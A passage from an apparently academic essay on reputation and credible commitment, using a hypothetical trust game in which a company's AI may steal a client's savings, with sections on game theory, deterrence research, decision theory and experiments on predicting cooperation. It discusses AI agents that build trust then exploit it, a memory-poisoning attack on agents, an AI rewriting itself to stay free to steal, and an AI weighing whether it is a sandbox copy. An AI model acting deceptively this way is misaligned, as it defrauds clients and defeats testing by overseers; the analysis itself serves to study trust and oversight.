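Leaving a policy untested can help a party that makes empty threats, but it can hurt one that makes honest promises. If Alice thinks the AI is 70% likely to cooperate when it is certain to, she expects to lose 12.5 on average by hiring it, so she walks out and never learns she was wrong. If she trusts it too much, she hires it and discovers her mistake.

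Alice could pay to find out. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that the AI always cooperates and 40% likely that it always steals. Hiring it for one day costs her 25 on average, but if the trial goes well she can return every day and make 25 each time. The trial is worthwhile if

0.6 × 25δ/(1 − δ) > 25

which holds when her discount factor δ is above 0.625. A client who will deal with Bobble only once has no such reason, and would rather let somebody else run the risk. The trial is also less informative if an AI that would otherwise steal might cooperate to win her later business. She would then learn how it behaves on trial, but not what it will do once her later business no longer matters to it.

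Parties with different mistaken beliefs can settle on an outcome that they would not reach if they shared a correct belief. Suppose two firms disagree over a contract, and either could take the dispute to an arbitrator. Winning is worth 60 and losing costs 40, so a firm should file if its chance of winning is above 40%. Whatever the arbitrator's policy is, at least one firm has an even chance or better. But if each firm expects the arbitrator to favour the other and puts its own chance below 40%, neither files, so neither learns that at least one of them is wrong. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that adding a requirement they called consistency to other conditions on beliefs would ensure an outcome that some Nash equilibrium also produces. Kamada (2010) disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

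### Acts without the reasons behind them

A record of past play can list every action without showing what prompted it. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study a long-lived player who receives a private signal before each action. Later opponents see the actions but not the signals, so they can work out how often the player takes each action (the marginal distribution) but not which signals lead to which actions.

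Their main example is deterrence. Suppose a country watches its border with a sensor that is right 90% of the time. Each year a different neighbour decides whether to raid, and the country then checks the sensor and either fights or holds back. The country's payoffs, with numbers that fit Luo and Wolitzky's model, are:

| | Sensor quiet | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fight | 0.3 | 0 |

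In any single year the country would rather hold back, whatever the sensor shows. The neighbours would rather raid, unless a raid makes a fight sufficiently more likely. So the country would most like to be known for fighting after an alarm and at no other time. If the neighbours believed it would do this, they would stay at home, the sensor would be quiet in 90% of years, and the country's average payoff would be 0.9.

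Now suppose the neighbours raid every year. A country with this policy fights in 90% of years, but so does a country that ignores its sensor and fights at random 90% of the time. Neighbours who think the fighting is random have no reason to stop raiding, and as long as they continue, the record stays consistent with that belief. The country averages 0.1. Earlier reputation theorems guarantee it no more than this, which is useless to a country that could get 0.37 by never fighting.

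Luo and Wolitzky close the gap by using what the neighbours know about the country's incentives. Suppose a country that fights at random fought in one quiet year and held back in one year with an alarm. It received 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Had it held back in the quiet year and fought after the alarm, it would have received 1 + 0 = 1. The country would have gained 0.4, and outsiders would have seen no difference because the number of fights is the same. Later sections call such a change an undetectable deviation. A rational country would therefore never fight at random. Neighbours who know its payoffs and see it fight in 90% of years can conclude that the fights follow alarms, and they stop raiding. If the neighbours give any positive probability to a type committed to this policy, and to no other committed type that would leave the same record, a patient country is guaranteed a payoff of about 0.9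 in every equilibrium.

The argument works if x + y < 1, where x is the country's payoff from fighting when the sensor is quiet and y is its payoff from holding back after an alarm. If attacking a peaceful neighbour brings plunder, so that x = 0.8 and the sum is 1.1, the country gains by shifting its fights from alarm years to quiet ones. Neighbours foresee this and raid, and if they initially think the country is very unlikely to be the committed type, its payoff is close to 0.37. The country would benefit greatly from a reputation for measured retaliation, but it cannot acquire one by fighting at the right frequency.

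In general, Luo and Wolitzky hold fixed how often each signal s occurs and how often each action a occurs, and ask which way of pairing them pays the player most:

maximise Σ γ(s, a) u(s, a)

where γ(s, a) is the share of rounds with signal s and action a, and u is the player's payoff. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as matching factories to shops at the lowest shipping cost. A patient player can secure the Stackelberg payoff if the Stackelberg strategy is the only solution, and remains so for every response that opponents might rationally make after misreading the record. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy "confound-defeating".

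Incentives cannot rule out a commitment type that fights at random, and the result fails if the neighbours think such a type is likely enough. Luo and Wolitzky show that the result holds if the neighbours think the type that fights only after alarms is sufficiently more likely than other types that fight equally often.

The same problem arises with promises. In a second example, the chef of a seafood restaurant sees each day whether the catch is good, which happens half the time, and decides whether to cook with care. A customer gains 2 from good fish cooked carefully and loses 1 from any other meal. A visit is worth 0.5 on average if the chef takes care exactly when the fish is good, but −0.25 if the chef takes care on half the evenings regardless of the fish. Both chefs have the same record of careful cooking, but customers should trust only the first. A patient chef can earn that trust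 if careful cooking is harder with bad fish than with good. If it is easier with bad fish, a customer who believes the chef is probably ordinary will stay away.

These results require opponents to learn the player's action in every round, though not the reasons for it. Luo and Wolitzky point out that the results may not hold when a client's refusal hides the action, as it now does in the trust game. They cite a 2008 paper by Jeffrey Ely, Fudenberg and Levine in which clients can stop dealing with an expert. Adding well-behaved commitment types to that model did not restore the expert's commitment payoff.

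### Noisy reports and short memories

Suppose Bobble resumes its evening reports, but one report in twenty is wrong. A report of theft no longer rules out the always-cooperating type, because the report may be a mistake. How much it changes the clients' beliefs depends on what they expected beforehand.

Suppose a counterpart is 90% sure that the AI is the always-cooperating type. If they expect an ordinary Bobble to steal today, a report of theft lowers that confidence to 32%. If they expect even an ordinary Bobble to cooperate with 99% probability, the same report lowers it only to 88%, because they will attribute the report to error.

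That is enough to make a reputation fade, because an ordinary Bobble can't keep its clients convinced forever that it is the committed type. If clients expected the two types to behave differently, they would eventually be able to tell them apart from the reports. Their belief can therefore stay high only if they expect the ordinary type to cooperate almost as reliably as the committed one. But then a report of theft would hardly change their belief, and the next client would hire Bobble anyway. An ordinary Bobble could take the extra 125 and lose almost no future business, so it would steal, which contradicts the clients' expectation.

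In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved the general result that, when monitoring is imperfect, a player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for a strategy that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. Their companion paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extends this to cases where the player cannot see what the other side believes.

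A patient player can profit from a reputation that will eventually fade, because the Fudenberg-Levine bound concerns discounted income from the first day onward. At δ = 0.999, Bobble's earnings after day 5,000 make up less than 1% of the total value, discounted to the start. The loss falls mainly on clients who arrive late, for whom the early years of good conduct are poor evidence of Bobble's current policy.

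Many records cover only recent play. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, gives the example of eBay, which disclosed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the last six months but not exactly when. In his model, each customer sees only how often the seller made an effort in the last K rounds, without the order, and doesn't know how long the seller has been in business. Pei proves that a patient seller can secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium for any K of at least 1, so even when customers see only the previous round.

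The theorem assumes that effort costs the seller less when the customer trusts it than when she does not. A seller repairs its record only if customers will trust it more afterwards, and under this assumption it has more reason to make an effort once they do. So if repairing the record is worthwhile while trust is low, letting it deteriorate again cannot be worthwhile once trust is high. Pei calls this the no-back-loop property. It implies that the seller shirks with a clean record over the last K rounds at most once in the whole life of the business. A customer who sees a clean record and doesn't know the date can almost rule out having arrived in that round, so she buys.

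Bobble does not meet this assumption, because cooperating costs it 125 when a client trusts it and nothing when she walks out. For sellers whose costs rise with buyers' trust, Pei cites a 2014 result by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz that does require a long enough memory. Small differences in what buyers observe also matter. Pei had earlier studied a model in which buyers saw the exact order of recent actions and what at least one earlier buyer had done, and found an equilibrium in which the seller gets no benefit from its reputation.

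Longer memories can also make customers worse off. Suppose customers, like Bobble's clients, buy if they think good service is at least 80% likely, and a seller shirks once every K rounds. Each customer sees the last K rounds, which include one lapse, so she knows the seller isn't the committed type. But she can't tell when the lapse occurred, so she puts the chance of another one today at about 1/K. If K is ten, that is 10%, so she buys, and the seller can continue the cycle. If K is four, it is 25%, and she refuses. Customers with short memories are thus more willing to punish a seller for a lapse, and Pei shows that customers get nearly the best possible service in every equilibrium if and only if K is below some cutoff.

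### When the agent behind the record changes

All these results assume that whoever built the record is still making the choices. Suppose Bobble's AI either always cooperates or always steals, and that between one client and the next, Bobble secretly replaces it with probability h. A share r of the replacements cooperate. Even after a flawless record, the next client's forecast cannot exceed

1 − h(1 − r)

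If h and r are both one half, this is 75%. Alice needs more than 80%, so no record of this kind, however long, could persuade her.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that AI agents built on language models are in roughly this position. Several groups have proposed giving such agents persistent identifiers and reputation scores, so that strangers can decide whether to assign them a task. The paper lists eight conditions that a reputation system relies on. The rated party must keep the same identity, behave consistently and interact repeatedly, and both it and the community must remember. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishments. The punishments must hurt it, and a new identity must be hard to create.

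An AI agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, a stored memory and the software that connects them. An operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name or ratings. Hu and colleagues compare such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. Outsiders can alter the agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, just by sending them queries.

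An operator can also abandon a bad record by restarting the same agent under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are free, no equilibrium does better than one in which every newcomer must accept poor treatment before others trust it. A third possibility is to copy a trusted agent and modify the copy, which others may trust because it resembles the original.

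Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. They recommend monitoring the agents in real time and cryptographically binding each name to one configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the record.

They argue convincingly that a name alone is a poor basis for prediction, but their broader conclusion confuses two functions of reputation. A record can help a client predict an agent's conduct, and it can give the agent a reason to behave well. Only the second function requires that punishment hurt the agent. Clients can learn to predict the commitment types in reputation models, even though those types don't respond to punishment. An agent with a fixed and verified configuration could earn a useful record in the same way, even if punishment had no effect on it.

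The incentive could also fall on the operator. In the trust game, the company Bobble loses future clients when its AI steals. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator, just as a corporation's reputation works because its shareholders and executives bear the losses. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, until some have no responsible owner. They mention a proposal by Yonathan Arbel and co-authors to assign agents to a new kind of legal corporation. This would keep an owner in place and attach the record to whoever bears the losses from bad conduct.

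### When the stakes change

Hu and colleagues also describe an agent that completes thousands of small transactions within hours and then exploits the resulting trust in a single large one. An agent can do this without changing its policy. At δ = 0.99, an ordinary Bobble that cooperates gives up $125,000 today to protect future income worth $2.475 million. If a client arrives with $2 million instead of $100,000, and the payoffs grow in proportion, cooperating would mean giving up $2.5 million. Bobble would therefore steal from her even if nobody ever hired it again. A perfect record with small accounts is compatible with this policy, because no earlier client brought enough money to reveal it.

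Governments face the same uncertainty when they ask whether a state that backed down over a minor issue would fight over a major one. Schelling argued during the Cold War that failing to resist Soviet probes in one place would invite bolder action elsewhere. The political scientist Daryl Press disputes this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), with evidence from the European crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis. He compares two explanations of how leaders judge an opponent's threats. They might look at whether the opponent has kept its word, or only at whether it now has the power to carry out the threat and interests that make doing so worthwhile.

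Press argues that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by the Allies' history of keeping or breaking commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany.

In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press found that the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats between 1958 and 1962 and then backed down. If leaders judged threats by the record, Soviet credibility should have fallen, but American and British archives showed that it grew as Soviet power did. American and British officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, yet they did not use the Soviet record when they assessed Soviet threats.

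Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that Press looked for the effect of past actions in the wrong place. In reputation models, a record matters because it changes what others believe about a player's interests. Suppose a state's cost of fighting lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that it gives in to a demand worth 40 if fighting would cost more than that. Before the demand, observers put its expected cost at 50. If it gives in, they raise the estimate to 70, and if it refuses, they lower it to 20. Years later, an official might say that the state has little interest in fighting without mentioning the incident that led observers to believe it.

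They add that leaders in a crisis focus on new information, such as troop movements, because they have already accounted for the old information. The record should have more influence earlier, when a government decides whether to start a dispute. They cite Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than use force. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

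To test this, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Each measure started at 1 the following year and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. They controlled for military capabilities, distance, alliances, democracy and great-power status.

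| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | more than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had recently been in | more than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it had yielded to | about 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, against not in ten years (new territorial disputes only) | more than 15 times as high |
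| No victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

Yielding has a stronger effect on later challenges when the new dispute resembles the old one. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges (p = 0.067). A change of leader made no detectable difference, which suggests that challengers attribute the record to the country rather than to its leader.

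These are correlations, and Press favours the most obvious alternative explanation, which is that a country may yield because it is temporarily weak or divided, and others may challenge it the next year because it still is. Controls for military capabilities capture only part of such weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found an effect when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, but that method removes only lasting differences between pairs, so temporary weakness could still explain the result.

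The two positions are closer than they first appear. Dartmouth College, where Press taught, quotes him as saying that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises", so the record could still matter before a crisis begins. He also acknowledged in his earlier work that if leaders used an opponent's history to estimate its interests, that would be evidence that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reject the strong version of Schelling's view, in which every commitment depends on every other.

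They still disagree about what governments should do. Press concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think leaders are right to consider what backing down will teach others. *What American Credibility Myth?*, their article in War on the Rocks, points to similar findings from civil conflicts, where governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. A sceptic who replied in the same publication granted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in country A to coerce country B. The 60% figure doesn't settle that question, because it averages over all the countries that had not been party to the earlier dispute, and most of them were not deciding whether to give in to an American threat.

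## How a prediction can track a choice not yet made

Suppose Bobble has no earlier clients and Alice will deal with it only once, so she must predict the AI's choice from the way it makes decisions. Philosophers have studied this situation through two thought experiments and disagree about how the party being predicted should act.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor forecast yesterday that the player would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right with probability p, players who take only the opaque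 box average $1,000,000p, and players who take both average $1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000. Those who take only the opaque box average more whenever p is above 50.05%.

Derek Parfit described a case closer to Alice's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers a passing driver a large reward to take him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

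Newcomb's player chooses without knowing whether the million is in the box. The stranded man would choose after the rescue, when he already has the benefit that depended on the prediction. Bobble's AI is in the stranded man's position, because it decides what to do with the money after Alice has hired it.

In the trust game, the AI's decision procedure affects both Alice's prediction and the AI's choice. The choice does not affect the prediction, because it comes later. If Bobble rewrites the procedure before Alice examines it, both the prediction and the choice change. If a hacker seizes control of the AI after she has hired it, only the choice changes. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether an agent's own deliberation is more like the rewrite or the hack.

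### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose Alice's predictor is right with probability p, whether the AI is disposed to cooperate or to steal, and she hires only if it forecasts cooperation. In thousands of dollars, an AI disposed to cooperate earns 25 when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong, an average of 25p. An AI disposed to steal earns 150 when the forecast is wrong, an average of 150(1 − p). Cooperation pays more if

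25p > 150(1 − p), or p > 6/7

which is about 85.7%.

| Accuracy | Disposed to cooperate | Disposed to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 24.8 | 1.5 |

At 80% accuracy, Bobble would do better to build a thief and hope that Alice hires it, but at 90% it would do better to build an honest AI. The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because a thief that Alice hires makes six times as much as an honest AI, while taking both boxes adds only $1,000 to a possible million.

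Real predictors may recognise one disposition better than the other. An AI then does better by cooperating if Alice hires honest AIs more than six times as often as she hires thieves.

Alice also needs to know how common honest AIs are. If half of the AIs on offer are honest and her predictor is 80% accurate, an AI that passes has an 80% chance of being honest, and she would just break even by hiring it. But thieves earn more than honest AIs at this accuracy, so companies have a reason to build more of them, and as their share grows, Alice stops hiring. At 90% accuracy, she would hire an AI that passes as long as at least 31% of those on offer are honest, and honest AIs would then earn more than thieves. The predictor can therefore keep honest AIs in the market once they are fairly common, but it can't help the first few companies that build honest AIs when most others build thieves. It can't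 eliminate thieves either, because if more than about 97% of AIs were honest, Alice would hire even those that failed the test, and it would no longer deter companies from building thieves.

### What the agent does once Alice has hired it

A causal reasoner that already has Alice's money takes the 150. It would make the same choice if it had to decide before learning whether she would hire it, because it treats the probability h that she hires as the same whichever option it picks, and 150h is more than 25h.

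An evidential reasoner's choice depends on whether it already knows that Alice has hired it. Before it knows, a decision to cooperate is evidence that she predicted cooperation, so it compares 25p with 150(1 − p) and cooperates if p is above 6/7. Once it knows she has hired it, its choice gives it no further evidence about her prediction, so it steals. For the same reason, an evidential reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. If Alice's predictor can foresee what the AI will do once it has her money, an evidential AI is no more trustworthy than a causal one.

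A functional reasoner makes the same comparison as the evidential reasoner that doesn't yet know whether Alice has hired it, but keeps making it after she has. It reasons that if its procedure produced theft in this situation, Alice would probably have walked out. It cooperates when Alice's predictor is 90% accurate and steals when the accuracy is 80%. Alice can therefore rely on a functional AI only if her predictor is good and the AI knows this.

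A causal reasoner can see all of this in advance. If it could bind itself before Alice examined it, and her predictor were 90% accurate, it would expect $22,500 rather than the $15,000 it would get as a thief. It should therefore pay up to $7,500 for that ability. At 80% accuracy, it would refuse to bind itself even for free. Without a binding, Alice has no reason to believe its promise if her predictor is good.

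The timing of a commitment matters. Suppose Alice copied the AI's code on Sunday, and on Monday the AI gains the power to rewrite itself. By causal reasoning, it should make itself cooperate with anyone who examines it from Monday onwards, because the change will affect their predictions. But it should leave itself free to steal from Alice, because her prediction comes from the Sunday copy and the rewrite can't affect it. If Alice can foresee this rewrite from the old code, she walks out.

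### Whether keeping the promise is rational

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known argument that keeping such a promise is rational. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act that benefits it most, given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them, and defects against the rest.

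If people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition with certainty, constrained maximisers cooperate with one another and nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones then depends on the payoffs and on how often people judge each other's dispositions correctly.

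Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays nothing, and a lone defector gains 3 while the partner loses 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the probability that one of them is fooled by a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser can expect

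2rm − (1 − r)e

and a straightforward maximiser can expect 3re. Constraint therefore pays if

m/e > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

Recognition must be twice as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and six times as likely if only one person in ten is. In the trust game, nobody can exploit Bobble, so the required ratio is six however many people are constrained.

Gauthier argued from these calculations that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when another act would benefit the agent more.

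Parfit rejected that step. He imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally. In the same way, the stranded driver might have good reason to become someone who keeps promises, and still act irrationally when he hands over the reward.

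Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended taking both boxes on similar grounds in 1978. They argued that if a good predictor rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply misdescribes the problem. Alice rewards cooperation, whatever procedure leads to it, rather than irrationality as such, so a causal reasoner cannot complain that she is biased against its way of thinking. They also consider it a defect in causal theory that its followers would pay to stop following it. A functional reasoner gets the same benefit without binding itself, because it never wants to deviate.

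Critics reply that functional theory can demand terrible choices. In William MacAskill's example, a player must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor forecast that the player would choose the right. The player can see the bomb, and knows that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional theory recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there if the player's procedure chose left. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, called this sort of advice insane.

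A supporter can answer that people with this policy save $100 in nearly every such game and almost never meet a bomb. The critic can reply that a player who sees a bomb already knows this is one of the rare games that has one. The trust game has the same structure with lower stakes. By the time the AI decides, it has Alice's money, and cooperating costs it 125 for a benefit it has already received.

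Someone can accept Parfit's verdict on the act and still recommend most of what functional decision theory recommends. An agent could commit itself, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. It would then keep its promise to Alice whether or not it believed that doing so was rational at the time. Newcomb's player could make this commitment years before meeting a predictor, if people can bind themselves by a resolution alone.

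The dispute matters for credibility because of this last condition. Alice cares only whether the AI will cooperate, not whether it thinks cooperating is rational. But an agent that regards keeping its promise as irrational has a reason to look for a way out once it has her money. If it can revise its own dispositions, she has to predict whether it will revise this one. An agent that agrees with Gauthier, or with Yudkowsky and Soares, has no such reason, so its promise doesn't depend on preventing it from reconsidering.

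### Running the same computation

So far we have described the predictor only by its accuracy. But two predictors with the same accuracy can give the AI very different reasons to cooperate, depending on how they make their forecasts.

In the sandbox test, Alice runs an exact copy of the AI on the inputs that the original will later receive. This gives a functional reasoner its clearest reason to cooperate, because one decision settles what both the copy and the original do. A causal reasoner may also have some reason to cooperate if it can't tell whether it is the copy, because the copy's behavior causes Alice to hire or walk out. That reason grows with the probability the AI assigns to being tested.

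### Reasoning from similarity

Even if Alice has no code to run, she may believe that the AI thinks much as she does. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this can be enough for two strangers to cooperate, and called the reasoning superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes his starting point: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." In a symmetric game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ideal reasoners with the same information must therefore either both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so they cooperate.

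A causal theorist can accept that ideal reasoners choose alike and still reject the last step. If defection is rational, both players will defect, and the fact that they would be better off if cooperation were rational doesn't show that it is. Hofstadter would reply that the players are still working out which choice is rational, so they cannot treat the answer as already settled. When he invited 20 thoughtful acquaintances to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, 14 defected and six cooperated.

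Hofstadter's rule doesn't apply to the trust game, because Alice and Bobble have different options and payoffs. Fourny extends the rule to such games. He assumes that each player would have predicted the other's choice correctly, whatever that choice was. He then eliminates outcomes in rounds. Each round removes every outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee itself among the outcomes still possible.

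In the trust game, Alice can guarantee herself zero by walking out, so she would never hire an AI that was going to steal, and that outcome drops out. The only remaining outcome in which she hires gives her 25, so walking out drops out next. Alice hires and the AI cooperates. (Fourny's method requires that players are never indifferent between two outcomes, and here both get zero whenever Alice walks out. Breaking these ties by a tiny amount in either direction leads to the same result.)

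Fourny proves that his method leaves at most one outcome, though in some games it leaves none. He also proves that when an outcome remains, any other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. He points out that players need only believe they are predictable. People who sincerely believe this are less likely to betray others, whether or not they are predictable. If Alice relies on this, her safety depends on how well the AI thinks she can predict it, and she could lose everything if it learns that she predicts poorly.

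### Learning from similar agents and from outward signs

Alice might also learn about Bobble's AI from how similar AIs have behaved. Suppose a thousand AIs from the same developer have managed savings accounts, and 95% of them cooperated. She has never seen this one act, but it seems reasonable to forecast a 95% chance that it will cooperate, which is high enough for her to hire.

It is less clear whether the forecast gives the AI a reason to cooperate. If all the others run exactly the same procedure on the same inputs, a functional reasoner treats its decision as theirs too, so it can't decide to steal without supposing that they stole and that Alice saw it. If they only had similar training, this AI might consider something they never did, such as how much it could gain from their good reputation. Their record would then be the same whatever it decided. An evidential reasoner ordinarily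 treats its own choice as evidence about agents like itself, but if it has already read their record, its choice gives it no further evidence about what they did.

The effect on later clients won't deter the AI from stealing either. One theft lowers the group's cooperation rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the thief keeps the whole gain but shares the damage with a thousand others. Stealing is then close to an undetectable deviation, because Alice could not observe anything beforehand that distinguishes this AI from an honest one.

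Outward signs, such as a facial expression, raise the same difficulty. Suppose Alice has learned from experience that people who smile in a certain way tend to keep promises. If an intention to cheat spoils the smile, as it makes Parfit's stranded man blush, then even a causal reasoner has a reason to form an honest intention before meeting her. But this is a reason to have the intention during the meeting, not to act on it later. Gregory Kavka illustrated the problem in 1983 with a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays before the time comes to drink, and people who know that they will then have no reason to drink may find it impossible to intend to.

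If the smile comes from the shape of someone's face, it may still predict behaviour across a population, but it gives that person no reason to keep a promise, because they would look the same whatever they were about to do. An evidential reasoner might at first treat cooperating as a sign that it has the right sort of face, but once it has seen its face, cooperating gives it no further evidence about that.

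MacAskill thinks this dependence on method counts against functional theory. A predictor might do well at Newcomb's problem just by knowing that Scots usually take one box and the English usually take both. Under functional theory, a Scot should then take both, since the forecast doesn't depend on the Scot's reasoning. If the predictor gradually replaces facts about nationality with facts about how the player thinks, the recommended choice has to switch at some point, even though the predictor's accuracy may not have changed. Yudkowsky and Soares need an account of when two processes compute the same function, because without one it is hard to know where the switch should happen. A defender can reply that any theory that separates dependence from mere correlation has borderline cases. Evidential theory avoids this borderline case, but only by treating facts about nationality and facts about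 reasoning alike.

### Predicting strangers after a short conversation

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt make people keep promises they would gain by breaking, and that others can detect these emotions well enough for honest people to find one another. He tested the second claim with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993.

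Ninety-nine students met in groups of three and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the partner got nothing. The students could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promise. Afterwards, they chose their moves and predicted their partners' moves in separate rooms. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, a companion paper by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), explains that the experimenters paid each student one sum that combined the results of both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done.

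The 198 predictions turned out as follows:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted defection | 16 | 21 |

When the students predicted cooperation, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with the 73.7% of cases in which partners cooperated. When they predicted defection, they were right 56.8% of the time, compared with the 26.3% of cases in which partners defected. Chance would very rarely produce such a result. Overall, the students were right in 76.3% of cases, only slightly more than the 73.7% they would have got right by predicting cooperation every time.

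They can't have relied simply on whether a partner promised to cooperate. Frank and colleagues recorded several of the groups that were allowed to make promises, and in every one of them each person promised each partner to cooperate. Promises still seem to have affected behaviour. When they could make promises, economics students defected in 28.6% of their choices and other students in 25.9%. In groups that could not make promises, some of which also had less time to talk, the rates were 71.8% and 47.3%.

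Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of the original study and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by those odds when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions contain no information about the partner's choice. The ratio is about 5.5 for the table above and 2.19 for the six studies combined, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

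One of the new studies found no accuracy (a ratio of 0.90), and the other two found ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. In the study with the ratio of 4.00, the players would learn each other's decisions, so they had a reputation to consider. Excluding that study lowers the combined ratio to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues suggest that group size may explain the null result, because participants in that study met in threes and fours and had less chance to study each partner. Sparks and colleagues also excluded players who openly said they would defect, since their partners always predicted this correctly.

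People do worse when they don't know they will have to make predictions. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had groups of three strangers chat for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The players' guesses about how their partners had treated them were right in 109 of 206 cases, against 108.1 expected by chance. Guessing cooperation every time would have been right in 136. More than 90% of players made the same choice towards both partners, so erratic behaviour doesn't explain the failure. An earlier study had linked selfish play to crossing one's arms, leaning back and touching one's hands or face, but these cues did not predict defection here.

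In 87% of cases, players expected the other player to make the same choice they had, whether to cooperate or defect. This resembles Hofstadter's reasoning from similarity, but it didn't help them guess correctly, which suggests that two strangers' choices were barely correlated. The players guessed after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices rather than forecasting.

Other studies find some skill, but not much. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked people to watch a television game show in which contestants play a Prisoner's Dilemma. On average, viewers rated the contestants who cooperated only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who defected. They correctly expected women, and contestants who volunteered a promise, to cooperate more often. A contestant can decide whether to make a promise. Being a woman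 also predicts cooperation, but it gives a contestant no reason to keep a promise she has made.

Conversation can increase cooperation much more than such accuracy would suggest. In an Amsterdam experiment reported in *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), 21% of players cooperated when they chose before meeting their partner. That rose to 43% after two minutes of talk in which they could not make promises, and to 77% after two minutes of unrestricted talk. The paper attributes about three quarters of the total increase to players judging what type of person they faced, and the rest to players feeling bound by their own promises. But it points out that behaviour depends on how well people think they can judge a partner, and the subjects could predict their partners only to some extent. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other to, so misplaced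 confidence on both sides can also produce cooperation.

### Whether people reach the threshold

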